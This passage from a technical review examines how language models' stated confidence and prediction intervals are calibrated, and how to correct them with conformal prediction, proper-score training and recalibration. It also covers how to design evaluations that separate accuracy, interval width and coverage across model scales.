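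For the prediction-market study's 1,501 questions, the formula gives a standard error of 0.0039, close to the 0.0041 implied by the published interval for the two Opus versions. KalshiBench's 300 questions are enough to confirm Claude's large lead in Brier score, but not to rank Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek, whose scores are within 0.008 of each other.

It is even harder to tell which term changed, because the terms depend on how analysts group the forecasts. Murphy's split is exact only when all the forecasts in a group are identical. In practice, analysts put everything between 90% and 100% together, which hides any difference between events a model gives 91% and 99%. In the Foresight Arena simulation, the three terms together differ from the actual Brier score by as much as 0.0034, while the three best simulated agents are only 0.0015 apart.

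Narrower groups reduce this error but contain fewer forecasts, so chance makes both resolution and reliability look larger than they are. With 300 questions in ten groups, a forecaster with no information would show a resolution of about 0.007, close to what Kimi and DeepSeek achieved with their stated probabilities. Even with about 1,500 questions, the interval for Opus's reliability runs from 0.007 to 0.021, so a test of that size might not clearly separate two models whose reliability differs threefold.

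## Why are intervals too narrow, and can that be corrected separately?

Asking a language model for a 99% interval instead of a 90% one may barely raise its coverage, the share of intervals that contain the right answer. Epstein and colleagues found this with FermiEval, a set of estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. Answers are given to the nearest power of ten. For example, the answer to how many pounds of ants live on Earth is 10¹¹. The model gives its interval as two powers of ten, one for each end.

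In one test, small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI gave intervals for 500 questions, at nominal levels from 90% to 99.8%. Their 99% intervals contained the true answer about 65% of the time, and coverage was much the same at the other levels. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. If errors were normally distributed and the ratio of the model's stated spread to its actual error stayed fixed, a model with 63% coverage at the 90% level would reach 84% at 99%. GPT-4o-mini therefore either hardly widened its intervals at the higher levels or missed by so much that the extra width made no difference.

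The interval scores suggest that GPT-4o-mini's intervals barely changed between the 90% and 95% levels and that its misses were large. Its average score roughly doubled, from 27.9 to 55.6, as one would expect if the intervals stayed about the same, because the penalty for a miss also doubles. If the average interval at the 90% level spanned three orders of magnitude, a score of 27.9 implies that the average miss was more than three orders of magnitude outside it.

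Some misses may come from errors in the answer key. One of the four published examples gives 10¹³ as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The state covers about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny about 2.9 square centimetres, so the number is closer to 4 × 10¹⁴. An interval of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ would therefore be correct but count as a miss. If many answers in the key are wrong, coverage will level off below 100% however well calibrated the model is.

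Epstein and colleagues also ran FermiEval on three open models with 1.1 to 32 billion parameters. All three were overconfident, but they came from different families, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

### A slice of the distribution

Epstein and colleagues propose that a model has a sound distribution for the answer but uses only a slice of it for each response, as if that slice were the whole. They call this a "perception tunnel". The slice always holds the same share of the probability, β, but its position is random. If β is 65%, the slice might run from the 10th to the 75th percentile in one response and from the 30th to the 95th in the next.

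A model's 99% interval for its slice covers 99% of 65%, or 64%, of the full distribution. Coverage is therefore β times the nominal level, and rises only from 59% to 65% as the nominal level goes from 90% to 99.8%. This fits the plateau fairly well. GPT-4o-mini's 63% coverage at the 90% level is slightly above the predicted 59%, but each measured figure has a standard error of about two points.

A more distinctive prediction is that the interval should move when the same question is asked again. If β is 65%, the lower ends of a model's 90% intervals would be spread evenly between about the 3rd and 38th percentiles of its full distribution. The lowest twentieth of them would lie below the 5th percentile, which is where the lower end of a correct 90% interval belongs. Likewise, the highest twentieth of the upper ends would lie above the 95th percentile. Epstein and colleagues prove that pooling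 the ends and taking these two cutoffs recovers the right interval for any β, so the correction doesn't require knowing β.

Repeated sampling would be the best test of the hypothesis, but they did not try it because of its cost. The hypothesis would be hard to defend if a model gave nearly the same interval every time, or if the pooled intervals still covered only about 65%. It also assumes that the full distribution is right, so it can't explain misses that come from a false belief or the wrong units.

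Other causes could produce narrow intervals on their own. Models may imitate the narrow confidence intervals in published surveys, or learn from raters who prefer precise answers. Post-training probably contributes, since Nakkiran and colleagues found overconfidence mainly in post-trained models, and post-training worsened Llama 3.1's long-range epidemic forecasts.

### Do models hold more uncertainty than they state?

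Epstein and colleagues also estimated GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty from its token probabilities. They had it answer with a single integer, took the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens, and selected integers from most to least probable until their combined probability passed the nominal level. The interval runs from the lowest selected integer to the highest.

| Nominal level | Coverage, stated interval | Coverage, token probabilities | Interval score, stated interval | Interval score, token probabilities |
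|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

The token probabilities evidently contain much more uncertainty than the stated intervals. But using them made the interval score worse at the 90% level despite the higher coverage, because the penalty for extra width outweighed the reduction in the penalty for misses. Epstein and colleagues also describe stretching the distribution by an amount fitted to the training questions. If the published figures include this step, some of the added uncertainty came from those questions and not from the model.

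The two methods also differ in that the model could reason briefly before stating an interval but not before giving a single integer. An appendix to the paper suggests that reasoning itself narrows the distribution. Once a model has written out one calculation, its distribution no longer includes answers that a different calculation would have given.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this in a study of Eternis-Forecaster, a family of models trained to forecast news events. When the 32-billion-parameter version had to answer at once, its stated confidence was almost the same as after reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But reasoning concentrated the token probabilities on the leading answer for about two thirds of the questions. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and settled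 on the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes of the model's internal activity to predict whether its forecast would turn out right. The stated confidence of the 8-billion-parameter Eternis model averaged about 50%, while its accuracy was about 37%. They repeated the test on two general-purpose models, from the GLM family:

| Model | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, probe |
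|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

They conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". The probes' lower calibration errors don't establish that, because the probes were trained on thousands of forecasts marked right or wrong, and the same marks could have been used to recalibrate the stated confidence. In a separate test on mathematics problems, with a model already trained for calibration, recalibrated stated confidence had a slightly lower expected calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

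The AUROC is better evidence, since recalibration can't change how confidence ranks the answers. For the Eternis model, the probe ranked them no better than the stated confidence did, so there is no sign that the model contained information missing from its stated confidence. GLM-4.5-Air apparently did contain such information, since its probe's AUROC was still 0.110 higher (0.069 to 0.149) than that of its stated confidence after the researchers removed responses whose reasoning had revealed a probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the corresponding difference was 0.055, which could be due to chance.

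*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) sampled 100 continuations of each number series from Llama 2 7B. A probe could predict the spread of the 100 answers from the model's internal activations before it wrote the first digit. The model therefore represents a range of answers in advance, but that range describes the answers it would generate and may be far from the true value.

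### Correcting intervals after the fact

A user with enough past outcomes can correct the intervals without knowing why they are too narrow. The usual method is *split conformal prediction*. Suppose the small tower model has given 90% intervals for 19 towers whose heights are now known.

The first step is to score each tower by the distance in metres from its true height to the nearer end of its interval, counted as positive if the height fell outside the interval and negative if it fell inside. Suppose 11 heights fell inside, and the other eight towers have scores of 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 12, 16 and 27.

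The correction is the score at a particular rank, counting from the smallest. That rank is the nominal level times one more than the number of towers, rounded up if necessary. With 19 towers and a nominal level of 90%, the rank is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th-smallest score is 16 metres. The correction extends every new interval by 16 metres at both ends, so an interval from 284 to 316 metres becomes 268 to 332.

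This works because the next tower's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking once it joins the other 19. The corrected interval misses only if the score comes 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2 in 20. The argument doesn't require normal errors or a sensible model. It does require that the new tower be drawn in the same way as the old ones. (If the original intervals are too wide, the correction is negative and narrows them.)

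Epstein and colleagues calibrated their models on 500 questions and tested them on another 500. Coverage came close to the nominal level for every model, and interval scores improved by an average of 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%.

| Model | 90% level, stated | 90% level, corrected | 99% level, stated | 99% level, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 20.8 | 237.6 | 109.0 |
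| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 31.0 | 21.6 | 321.9 | 122.2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 28.9 | 23.3 | 318.6 | 125.3 |

Correcting the 99% intervals shrank the gap between the best and worst models' scores from 84 to 16 and moved Claude ahead of Grok. These corrections are less certain than those at other levels, because each depends on the fifth-largest of 500 scores.

### The width that remains

If users can correct coverage this easily, a model's original calibration matters much less. When errors are normally distributed, a corrected 90% interval is 3.29 times as wide as the typical error, whatever spread the model stated. The corrected intervals are 33 metres wide for all three versions of the large tower model, including the one that began with 38% coverage, and 66 metres wide for the small model. After correction, the remaining advantage of a more capable model is that its intervals are narrower.

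This width depends not only on the model's accuracy but also on whether it states larger spreads where its errors are larger. Suppose a model's typical error is 5 metres on half the towers and 15 metres on the rest. If its stated spreads are too small by the same factor in both groups, multiplying them all by one number gives 90% intervals 16 and 49 metres wide, with an average of 33. If it states the same spread for every tower, the corrected intervals must all be about 38 metres wide to reach 90% coverage overall. These intervals contain almost every height in the easy group but only 80% in the hard one.

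The conformal guarantee applies only to average coverage, so coverage can still be too low for the hard group. A user who knows which towers are hard can calibrate the groups separately, given enough past outcomes for each. Otherwise, only the model's own spreads can distinguish hard towers from easy ones, and multiplying every spread by the same factor doesn't change their ranking, just as recalibration didn't change the ranking of confidence in answers. Hobor and colleagues used a correction proportional to stated width, which brought coverage near 95% for most combinations of model, effort and dataset.

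Average width can also mislead when coverage is right. In *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, Min, Lu and colleagues (2026) imagine two doctors whose patients recover within four years in 60% of cases and within five years in 80%. Alice tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Bob tells a random three quarters of his patients "0 to 5 years" and the rest "0 years". Both are right 60% of the time, and Bob's intervals are shorter on average, at 3.75 years, even though a quarter of his patients get a useless answer. Min and colleagues suggest checking whether a method gives the same interval when run twice. Another option is the interval score, which takes into account how far each interval misses. Alice scores better than Bob on it, however long the slowest patients take to recover.

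### When the errors change

A correction learned on one kind of question can fail badly on another. *SteelAgent* (2026) reports 90% conformal intervals for the strength of steel, from a conventional machine-learning model. Coverage ranged from 91.0% to 37.6%, depending on which data the test held back from training, and was lowest when it held back an entire source. The intervals' average width stayed between 357 and 412 megapascals, so their width barely reflected the drop in coverage. If the errors were normal and unbiased, their spread in the worst case was more than three times what the intervals allowed for.

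Language models have the same problem. The probe for the 8-billion-parameter Eternis model had an ECE of 0.044 on questions like those it was trained on and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage. In Renda and colleagues' tests, models' distributions were too narrow for company finance and too wide for the labour market, so a correction factor fitted to one would make the other worse. *C-GRPO* (2026) proves a limit on how far coverage can fall as new questions differ more from those used for calibration. When a model calibrated on school mathematics answered much harder science questions, its coverage stayed well above that limit. This result is reassuring only if the user can tell how different the new questions are.

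Coverage can fall even when the model and the kind of question stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models on questions with a fixed list of possible answers. The method gives a set of answers, rather than an interval, that should include the right one 90% of the time. They varied the numerical precision of the model's parameters and the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its likeliest answers. For one choice of settings on MMLU-Pro, coverage was 90.2% when calibration used the same settings. When calibration used different ones, coverage averaged 63.9% and was 50.8% in the worst case.

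At a high temperature the probabilities are more even, and the right answer might nearly always have a probability of at least 8%. The method then includes every answer above 8%. If the temperature is then lowered, the right answer might have only 1%, and the method would leave it out. Using the most cautious threshold from all the settings restores the guarantee but makes the sets larger. Companies sometimes change such settings to save memory or time, and customers may not find out.

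A user who keeps recording outcomes will eventually notice a fall in coverage and can recalibrate. This is practical for daily forecasts, but not for estimates of a policy's effect over twenty years.

### Training for calibration

The spread of some models' predictions is too uninformative for rescaling to help. In *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict quantities such as a program's memory use or a molecule's solubility. They sampled several predictions for each question and used their spread to measure uncertainty. They trained one version with a separate reward for each prediction, based on its squared error, and another with a reward based on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of all the predictions together.

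Suppose the true value is 5 and the model predicts 3, 4 and 8. Of the three predictions, 8 has the largest squared error. But it is also the only one above the true value, so removing it raises the CRPS of the set from 0.89 to 1.25, whereas removing 3 raises it only to 1.00. The second reward is therefore higher for 8 than for 3.

Park and colleagues then applied the same rescaling to every version. The gap between actual and nominal coverage for 90% intervals still averaged 42 percentage points for the version trained on squared error, 15 for the one given ordinary fine-tuning, and 3 for the one trained on the CRPS. Training on squared error probably led the model to repeat nearly the same number whether or not it was right, and rescaling cannot turn a spread of zero into a useful interval. The version trained on the CRPS was also the most accurate of the three on the real datasets.

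Improving calibration can, however, make predictions less accurate. *GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict how much faster a program would run on a graphics chip than a reference version, by assigning probabilities to eight ranges of speedup. Among four models not trained for this task, the more accurate a model was, the worse its calibration. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest errors and the highest ECE (0.624), while DeepSeek-V4 had the largest errors and the lowest ECE (0.401). Training the open model GPT-OSS-20B with a reward for choosing the right range plus a Brier term reduced its ECE from 0.441 to 0.335, but its average error rose by a fifth. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) had introduced this kind of reward and proved that, among calibrated answers, it favours the one most likely to be right. The proof describes the ideal result, which a short period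 of training may not reach.

The choice of proper score also matters. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions from the news, with five proper scores as the reward. For each question the model made eight forecasts, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the eight. The five scores penalise mistakes differently. For example, the logarithmic score penalises a confident but wrong forecast much more than the Brier score does.

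They split each improvement into three parts. Bias is the tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall, information is variation in the forecasts that goes with the outcomes, and noise is variation that does not. The last three columns give each part's contribution as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score, on 965 new questions:

| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
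|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | | | |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Beta, weighted towards low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Beta, weighted towards 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |

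The logarithmic and Brier rewards gave almost the same Brier score, but the Brier reward gave more information and the logarithmic reward less noise. This difference remained when Turtel and colleagues repeated both with three random seeds each, although the average AUROCs were then identical. This suggests that the Brier-trained model should gain more from averaging repeated forecasts, which removes noise. It did in the main run, where taking the median of five forecasts raised its AUROC by 0.020, compared with 0.011 for the model trained with the logarithmic reward.

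Simpler methods might have achieved much of the improvement from training. Under all but the last reward, more than half of that improvement came from reducing bias, which a user with past outcomes can largely remove by adjusting the probabilities. Taking the median of five forecasts from the untrained model lowered its Brier score to 0.179, which achieved about a third of the improvement from training. Turtel and colleagues don't compare their trained models with a recalibrated untrained model, which would show how much of the gain remains after recalibration. Recalibration could not have supplied the added information, which lowered the score by at most 3.7% of its original value.

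## Which evaluation designs separate the effects across model scales?

If a small model's 90% intervals contain the true value 59% of the time and a larger model's do so 81% of the time, coverage alone doesn't show whether the larger model is making smaller errors or just giving wider intervals. A proper score such as CRPS isn't enough on its own either, because it can depend mostly on accuracy. All three versions of the large tower model have about half the small model's CRPS, although their coverage ranges from 38% to 81%.

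A model can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero even if its confidence is no higher on right answers than on wrong ones. If a model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, its confidence matches its accuracy, as both *CALIBER* (2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) point out. A larger model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence would also have an ECE of zero.

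The ECE also depends on how analysts group the answers, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes. Suppose a model states 82% confidence for half its answers and gets 92% of them right, and states 88% for the other half and gets 78% right. If the groups are 10 points wide, all the answers fall into one group with an average confidence and accuracy of 85%, so the ECE is zero. If the groups are five points wide, the ECE is 0.10. Models often state round numbers, which makes this worse because many of those values lie exactly on the boundary between two groups. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 91.4% of the confidence values from chat models without extended reasoning were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models.

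### Swapping centres and widths

If two models have given intervals for the same questions, an analyst can put the small model's widths around the large model's point estimates, and the reverse. For the tower models whose errors and stated spreads shrink in proportion, the coverage of 90% intervals would be:

| | Small model's widths | Large model's widths |
|---|---|---|
| Small model's centres | 59% | 32% |
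| Large model's centres | 90% | 59% |

Better centres raise coverage by 31 points with the small model's interval widths and by 27 points with the large model's. Narrower intervals lower it by the same amounts. The average is 29 points in each direction, and coverage stays at 59% because these two large effects cancel.

The swap needs only the data for each question, not new answers from the models. None of the language-model studies described so far reports such a swap, but the errors and coverage that Hobor and colleagues published allow a rough version for Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, if we assume normal errors. Intervals with Opus's centres and Haiku's widths would cover about 36% of true values, compared with 42.6% for Opus's own intervals. Intervals with Haiku's centres and Opus's widths would cover about 11%, compared with 9.5% for Haiku's own. Nearly all of the gap in coverage between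 the two models therefore comes from Opus's better estimates.

Swapping interval widths between models can mislead if each model gives wider intervals where its own errors are larger. Suppose two equally accurate models each have a typical error of 5 metres on half the towers and 15 metres on the other half, and no tower is hard for both. Each model's intervals correctly reflect its errors and have 90% coverage. Swapping the widths lowers coverage to 71% for both, because the narrow intervals now surround the less accurate estimates. An analyst who looked at only one of the two swaps might blame the widths or the centres. If both swaps have lower coverage than either original model, the likely explanation is that each model's widths partly track its own errors.

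When an interval is lopsided, the analyst should move the lower and upper distances separately. If a model estimates 300 metres and gives a range from 290 to 340, those distances are 10 and 40 metres. For quantities that vary over many orders of magnitude, it is better to move the ratios of the bounds to the estimate, because a range of plus or minus a million makes no sense around an estimate of 5,000.

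### Error, width and coverage together

Even without a swap, a study that reports error, width and coverage for the same intervals lets readers see which of them changed. McKenzie and colleagues did this for experts and novices, so they could explain why expertise barely changed coverage on the percentage questions.

Their design also controlled for general differences between the two groups, because each was expert on one subject and novice on the other. A similar test for language models might train one copy of a model further on medicine and another on law, then ask both copies questions on both subjects. The effect of knowledge would be a copy's coverage on its own subject minus its coverage on the other, averaged over the two copies. This average would cancel out differences in how hard the subjects are and how cautious the copies are. But the extra training might also change how confidently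 a copy answers in its own subject, and this design can't separate that change from the effect of knowledge.

Another design avoids comparing different models by varying the information a single model is given about each question. Qin and Andriushchenko gave their models the question alone, then with background text, then with a search tool. If the extra information reduces the typical error by a third, a model with a constant spread-error ratio should narrow its intervals by a third. This would show how a model's stated uncertainty responds to better information, although the stated uncertainty of larger models may not respond in the same way to information learned in training.

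The choice of centre can greatly affect the measured error. Qin and Andriushchenko asked for a median as well as an interval, but measured error from the interval's midpoint. If a model gives a range from 10 to 1,000 with a median of 100, the midpoint is 505. McKenzie and colleagues argue that midpoints are a good stand-in for people's best guesses, except perhaps near a natural limit such as zero. Many quantities in forecasting questions are close to such a limit relative to their uncertainty, so the median is safer.

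An average interval width may not show which intervals it includes. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026), which tests methods for finding formulas in data, counts a problem as successful if nominal 90% intervals cover at least 88% of outcomes, and averages the widths over successful problems only. Suppose one method succeeds on nine problems out of ten, with an average width of 20, and another succeeds only on the two easiest, with an average width of 8. The second method looks sharper because its failures are left out of the average. The paper warns that readers must consider this average together with the share of successful problems.

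### Comparing models at equal coverage

Correcting every model's intervals to the same coverage makes their widths comparable. The analyst has to set aside some outcomes for the correction. The factor by which a model's intervals have to grow measures its miscalibration, and their width after correction measures how useful the model can be. For the two tower models with 59% coverage, the factor is 2 for both, but the large model's corrected intervals are half as wide.

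Hobor and colleagues report that their models' intervals had to be made two to five times as wide. The true factor is probably twice that, because their formula extends the corrected interval on each side of the estimate by the correction times the *full* original width. A correction of 0.5 therefore leaves a centred interval unchanged, and a correction of 2 makes it four times as wide. Factors of 4 to 10 also better match the coverage they found. If the errors were normally distributed, GPT-5.2's 20% coverage would require a factor of nearly 8.

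They also recommend at least 15 calibration questions for each model and subject, but a 95% interval needs at least 19. With 15 questions, the conformal procedure uses the score at rank 0.95 × 16 = 15.2, rounded up to 16, and there are only 15 scores. Their own experiments set aside at most 30 questions for each combination of model, effort and subject. With 30, the correction equals the largest score, so one mistaken unit could determine the width of every corrected interval. For 90% intervals, 200 calibration questions are typically enough to bring actual coverage within about two percentage points of the target.

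Weather researchers face a related problem when some systems give probabilities and others only single numbers. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) argues for comparing AI and physics-based models with probabilistic measures. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) applies this approach to rainfall in Africa. It converts each system's output into a full distribution and then computes the CRPS. The conversion preserves the order of the forecasts, like the method in Arnold and colleagues' score decomposition.

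For systems that already produced an ensemble, the rainfall researchers used only the ensemble's average, which worked better than using the whole ensemble. This allows all systems to be compared on the same basis but discards the spread of each ensemble. The researchers warn that the score is probably too optimistic for short-range forecasts, because the correction can use information that would not be available in practice, and too pessimistic for long-range ones, where a real ensemble may contain extra information.

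An evaluation of language models should therefore correct the intervals in two ways. The first gives every question's interval the same width, or the same ratio of upper to lower end, so it uses only the model's estimates. The second multiplies the model's own widths by a constant. The difference in average width between the two versions measures how much the intervals narrow when their widths reflect which questions are hard. It was 5 metres for the model whose typical error was 5 metres on half the towers and 15 metres on the rest.

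### Several levels, both ends and the tails

An evaluation needs to test several nominal levels to show whether widening every interval by the same factor would correct its coverage. If a model's errors are normal and its stated spread is half its actual error, its 50%, 80%, 90% and 99% intervals cover 26%, 48%, 59% and 80% of outcomes, respectively. If coverage stops rising well before the 99% level, as it did for GPT-4o-mini, comparing the interval widths at each level shows whether the model failed to widen its intervals or made some very large errors.

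However, interval scores at different confidence levels are not directly comparable. Even a perfect forecaster's expected score gets worse as the level rises, from 3.5 times the typical error for 80% intervals to 4.1 for 90% and 4.7 for 95%. Qin and Andriushchenko found better scores at higher levels for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and took this as a sign that the intervals had widened appropriately. The improvement may instead come from using the same penalty for misses at all three levels, which would favour the wider intervals of an overconfident model.

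Counting misses above and below the interval separately reveals bias. If the intervals are centred but too narrow, the two rates are about equal, but if the estimates are shifted, nearly all the misses fall on one side. Models guessed too low on the American health questions. Hobor and colleagues found that the models beat a constant guess of 50% on 97.5% of the conditions affecting fewer than a fifth of people but on only 57.8% of those affecting more than half, so a test made up mostly of rare conditions would have hidden the bias.

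Pooling different kinds of forecast can hide errors that offset each other. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models trained to forecast series of numbers, proves that calibration error is never lower when computed separately for each forecast horizon than when all horizons are pooled. For example, if 99% of outcomes fall inside the short-range 90% intervals and 81% fall inside an equal number of long-range ones, pooled coverage is exactly 90%.

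The same study also groups forecasts by the value of the predicted quantile. For example, 90% of outcomes should fall below the predicted 90th percentile both when a model puts it near 30,000 coins and when it puts it near 500. This check is suited to detecting the failure that Merrill and colleagues found in the strategy game, where the 90th percentile was too low in many cases and far too high in others. Recalibration often repaired average calibration but only partly corrected these finer errors. One common method, fitted on the earliest fifth of the forecasts, improved calibration at individual horizons for 62% of model-dataset combinations.

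A score for the whole distribution, such as the CRPS, is needed to detect very high upper quantiles, but a few forecasts can dominate the average score. One graph by Merrill and colleagues leaves out five models whose average score for measles exceeded 100,000 cases. Reporting the median score alongside the mean shows whether such a model fails on most series or only a few.

### What counts as a larger model

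Comparing models of different sizes from one family comes closest to changing scale alone. In Shen's results for Google's Gemma 3 family, ECE on the school science questions fell from 0.687 with 1 billion parameters to 0.224 with 4 billion and 0.068 with 12 billion. Accuracy rose from 26% to 89%, but AUROC hardly changed (0.516, 0.544 and 0.509), so the largest model's confidence scores were no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Models in the same family may still differ in more than size. Shen's Llama series, for example, combines two small models from version 3.2 with a larger one from version 3.1.

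Comparing base and post-trained versions of the same model isolates the effect of post-training as a whole, but not of its individual steps. Testing both versions at two sizes, as Merrill and colleagues did with Llama 3.1, also shows whether that effect depends on scale.

Comparisons between successive generations and product tiers matter most to customers but are the hardest to interpret. A newer model may have more parameters, more recent training data and different post-training, and may reason by default where its predecessor did not. In the strategy game, 11 of the 28 models reasoned before answering, 11 could not, and six, including Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of the 28, could but did not under the default settings. Merrill and colleagues later turned on longer reasoning for three of the six in a smaller measles test, and the correlation between capability and performance changed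 by less than 0.03 at long range. This suggests that the reasoning settings had little effect on the measles result, but checking their effect on the game result would still require rerunning the game.

A capability index covers many more models but brings in differences between companies. Merrill and colleagues checked for this in several ways:

- They compared models only with others from the same company. On the quantities that can collapse, the correlation strengthened from −0.51 to −0.76.
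- They removed one company at a time. The correlation for all quantities in the game stayed between −0.35 and −0.53.
- They grouped the 28 models into 16 releases, because some were near-duplicates (two of the three Mistral entries were the same model). They then drew one model per release at random, 10,000 times, and every draw gave a negative correlation.

These checks make it unlikely that one company's practices explain the result. But they all use the same games, and within each company, more capable models still tend to be newer.

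Few companies have released enough models for a strong test within a single company. Merrill and colleagues note that the smallest two-sided p-value a rank correlation can reach with N models is 2/N!, where N! is the number of ways to order them. That is 0.017 for five models and 0.083 for four, so even a perfect ordering of four sizes can't reach the usual 5% threshold. With so few sizes, it makes more sense to test the difference between each size and the next on many questions.

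### Missing answers and selected questions

Models that answer fewer questions can look better than they are. In tests by Hobor and colleagues, DeepSeek's reasoning model had a median error of 5.9% at low effort, the lowest of any model. But it gave a valid answer to only 11% of the questions, because it usually used up its token allowance on reasoning and returned nothing. At high effort it answered every question, and its median error was 24.2%.

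The simplest remedy is to compare models only on questions that all of them answered. A second check is to calculate each model's coverage twice, counting its missing answers first as all misses and then as all hits. Haiku answered about 75% of the questions and covered 9.5% of those, so its coverage on the full set would be between 7% and 32%. Opus's would be at least 42%, so missing answers can't explain the gap between the two. They could explain the narrower gap between GPT-5.2 and its smaller relatives, where the ranges overlap.

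Merrill and colleagues included a model in a test only if it gave usable forecasts for at least 80% of the series. They tried to add three smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but two fell below this threshold on every test run. The third passed on three tests but gave usable forecasts for only 40% of the measles series. Most failures came from models that began to explain how one might build a forecast and never gave one, rather than from badly formatted numbers. The correlations therefore apply only to models above a certain level of competence.

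Missing and unusable answers can be informative. In the study by McKenzie and colleagues, 4% of people's intervals were unusable, and in nine out of ten of those cases someone had given a quantity instead of a percentage or the reverse. Language models make similar mistakes. An evaluation should report how many estimates are wrong by a factor of ten or more, and repeat the analysis without them. Taking logarithms limits the influence of these errors, but the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a sensible range of 0 to 5 deaths becomes infinitely wide.

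Choosing questions because a model got them wrong distorts the comparison more subtly. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 90% intervals for 1,000 quantities and misses 100. A benchmark designer who wants hard questions keeps those 100 and a random 100 of the others. The model's coverage on the new benchmark is 50%. A second model that is no better, but whose errors are unrelated to the first one's, still has 90% coverage. If designers select questions with last year's model, this year's model will appear better calibrated even if it isn't. In practice, models share many of their errors, which makes the effect smaller.

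Memorised answers tend to favour larger models because they remember more. Hager and colleagues note that questions both new to the models and hard for them are increasingly difficult to find. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, was built to stay difficult, but the leading models' accuracy rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year. If a model gets 99% of 1,000 questions right, there are only ten errors from which to judge its confidence. Evaluators can avoid the memory problem by asking about events after training ended, simulated worlds or unpublished statistics.

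### Difficulty

Larger models may look better calibrated simply because the same questions are easier for them. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Hobor and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues that found the same pattern in larger language models, while smaller ones were overconfident on both. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* likewise found that models were consistently underconfident on two sets of questions where they did well.

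Suppose a small model and a large model both state a confidence halfway between their actual accuracy and 80%. On a given test, the small model is right 50% of the time and states 65%, so it is overconfident by 15 points. The large model is right 90% of the time and states 85%, so it is underconfident by 5 points. Both models follow the same rule, but an analyst who sees only this test would conclude that scale improves calibration or even reverses overconfidence.

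Testing both models across a wide range of difficulty would show that they follow the same rule. On one set of questions, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* varied the difficulty by changing how close an estimate had to be to count as correct. For intervals, an analyst can vary difficulty by adding noise to the data or lengthening the forecast horizon. The analyst can then plot each model's spread-error ratio against its typical error and compare the models where their errors are equal.

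When matching questions by difficulty, it is better to grade difficulty using answers from models outside the comparison. Selecting questions by whether the compared models got them right can make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident or underconfident. The grading models should come from different companies than the compared models if possible, because related models are more likely to make the same errors.

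### How many questions

The standard error of a 75% coverage rate measured on 1,000 questions is √(0.75 × 0.25/1,000), or 1.4 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two models at that coverage is 1.9 points if their misses are unrelated. The true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 5.4 points, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level.

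Models that answer the same questions usually miss many of the same ones, and a paired test takes advantage of this. It considers only the questions where one model's interval contains the truth and the other's does not. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the smallest gap that such a test would detect 80% of the time as

2.8 × √(d/n),

where n is the number of questions and d is the share on which the models disagree. In its own example, two methods disagreed on 35 of 200 questions, so the smallest detectable gap was 8.3 points. With 1,000 questions and 15% disagreement it would be 3.4 points. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models on standard benchmarks and found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one (a median factor of 2.15, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39).

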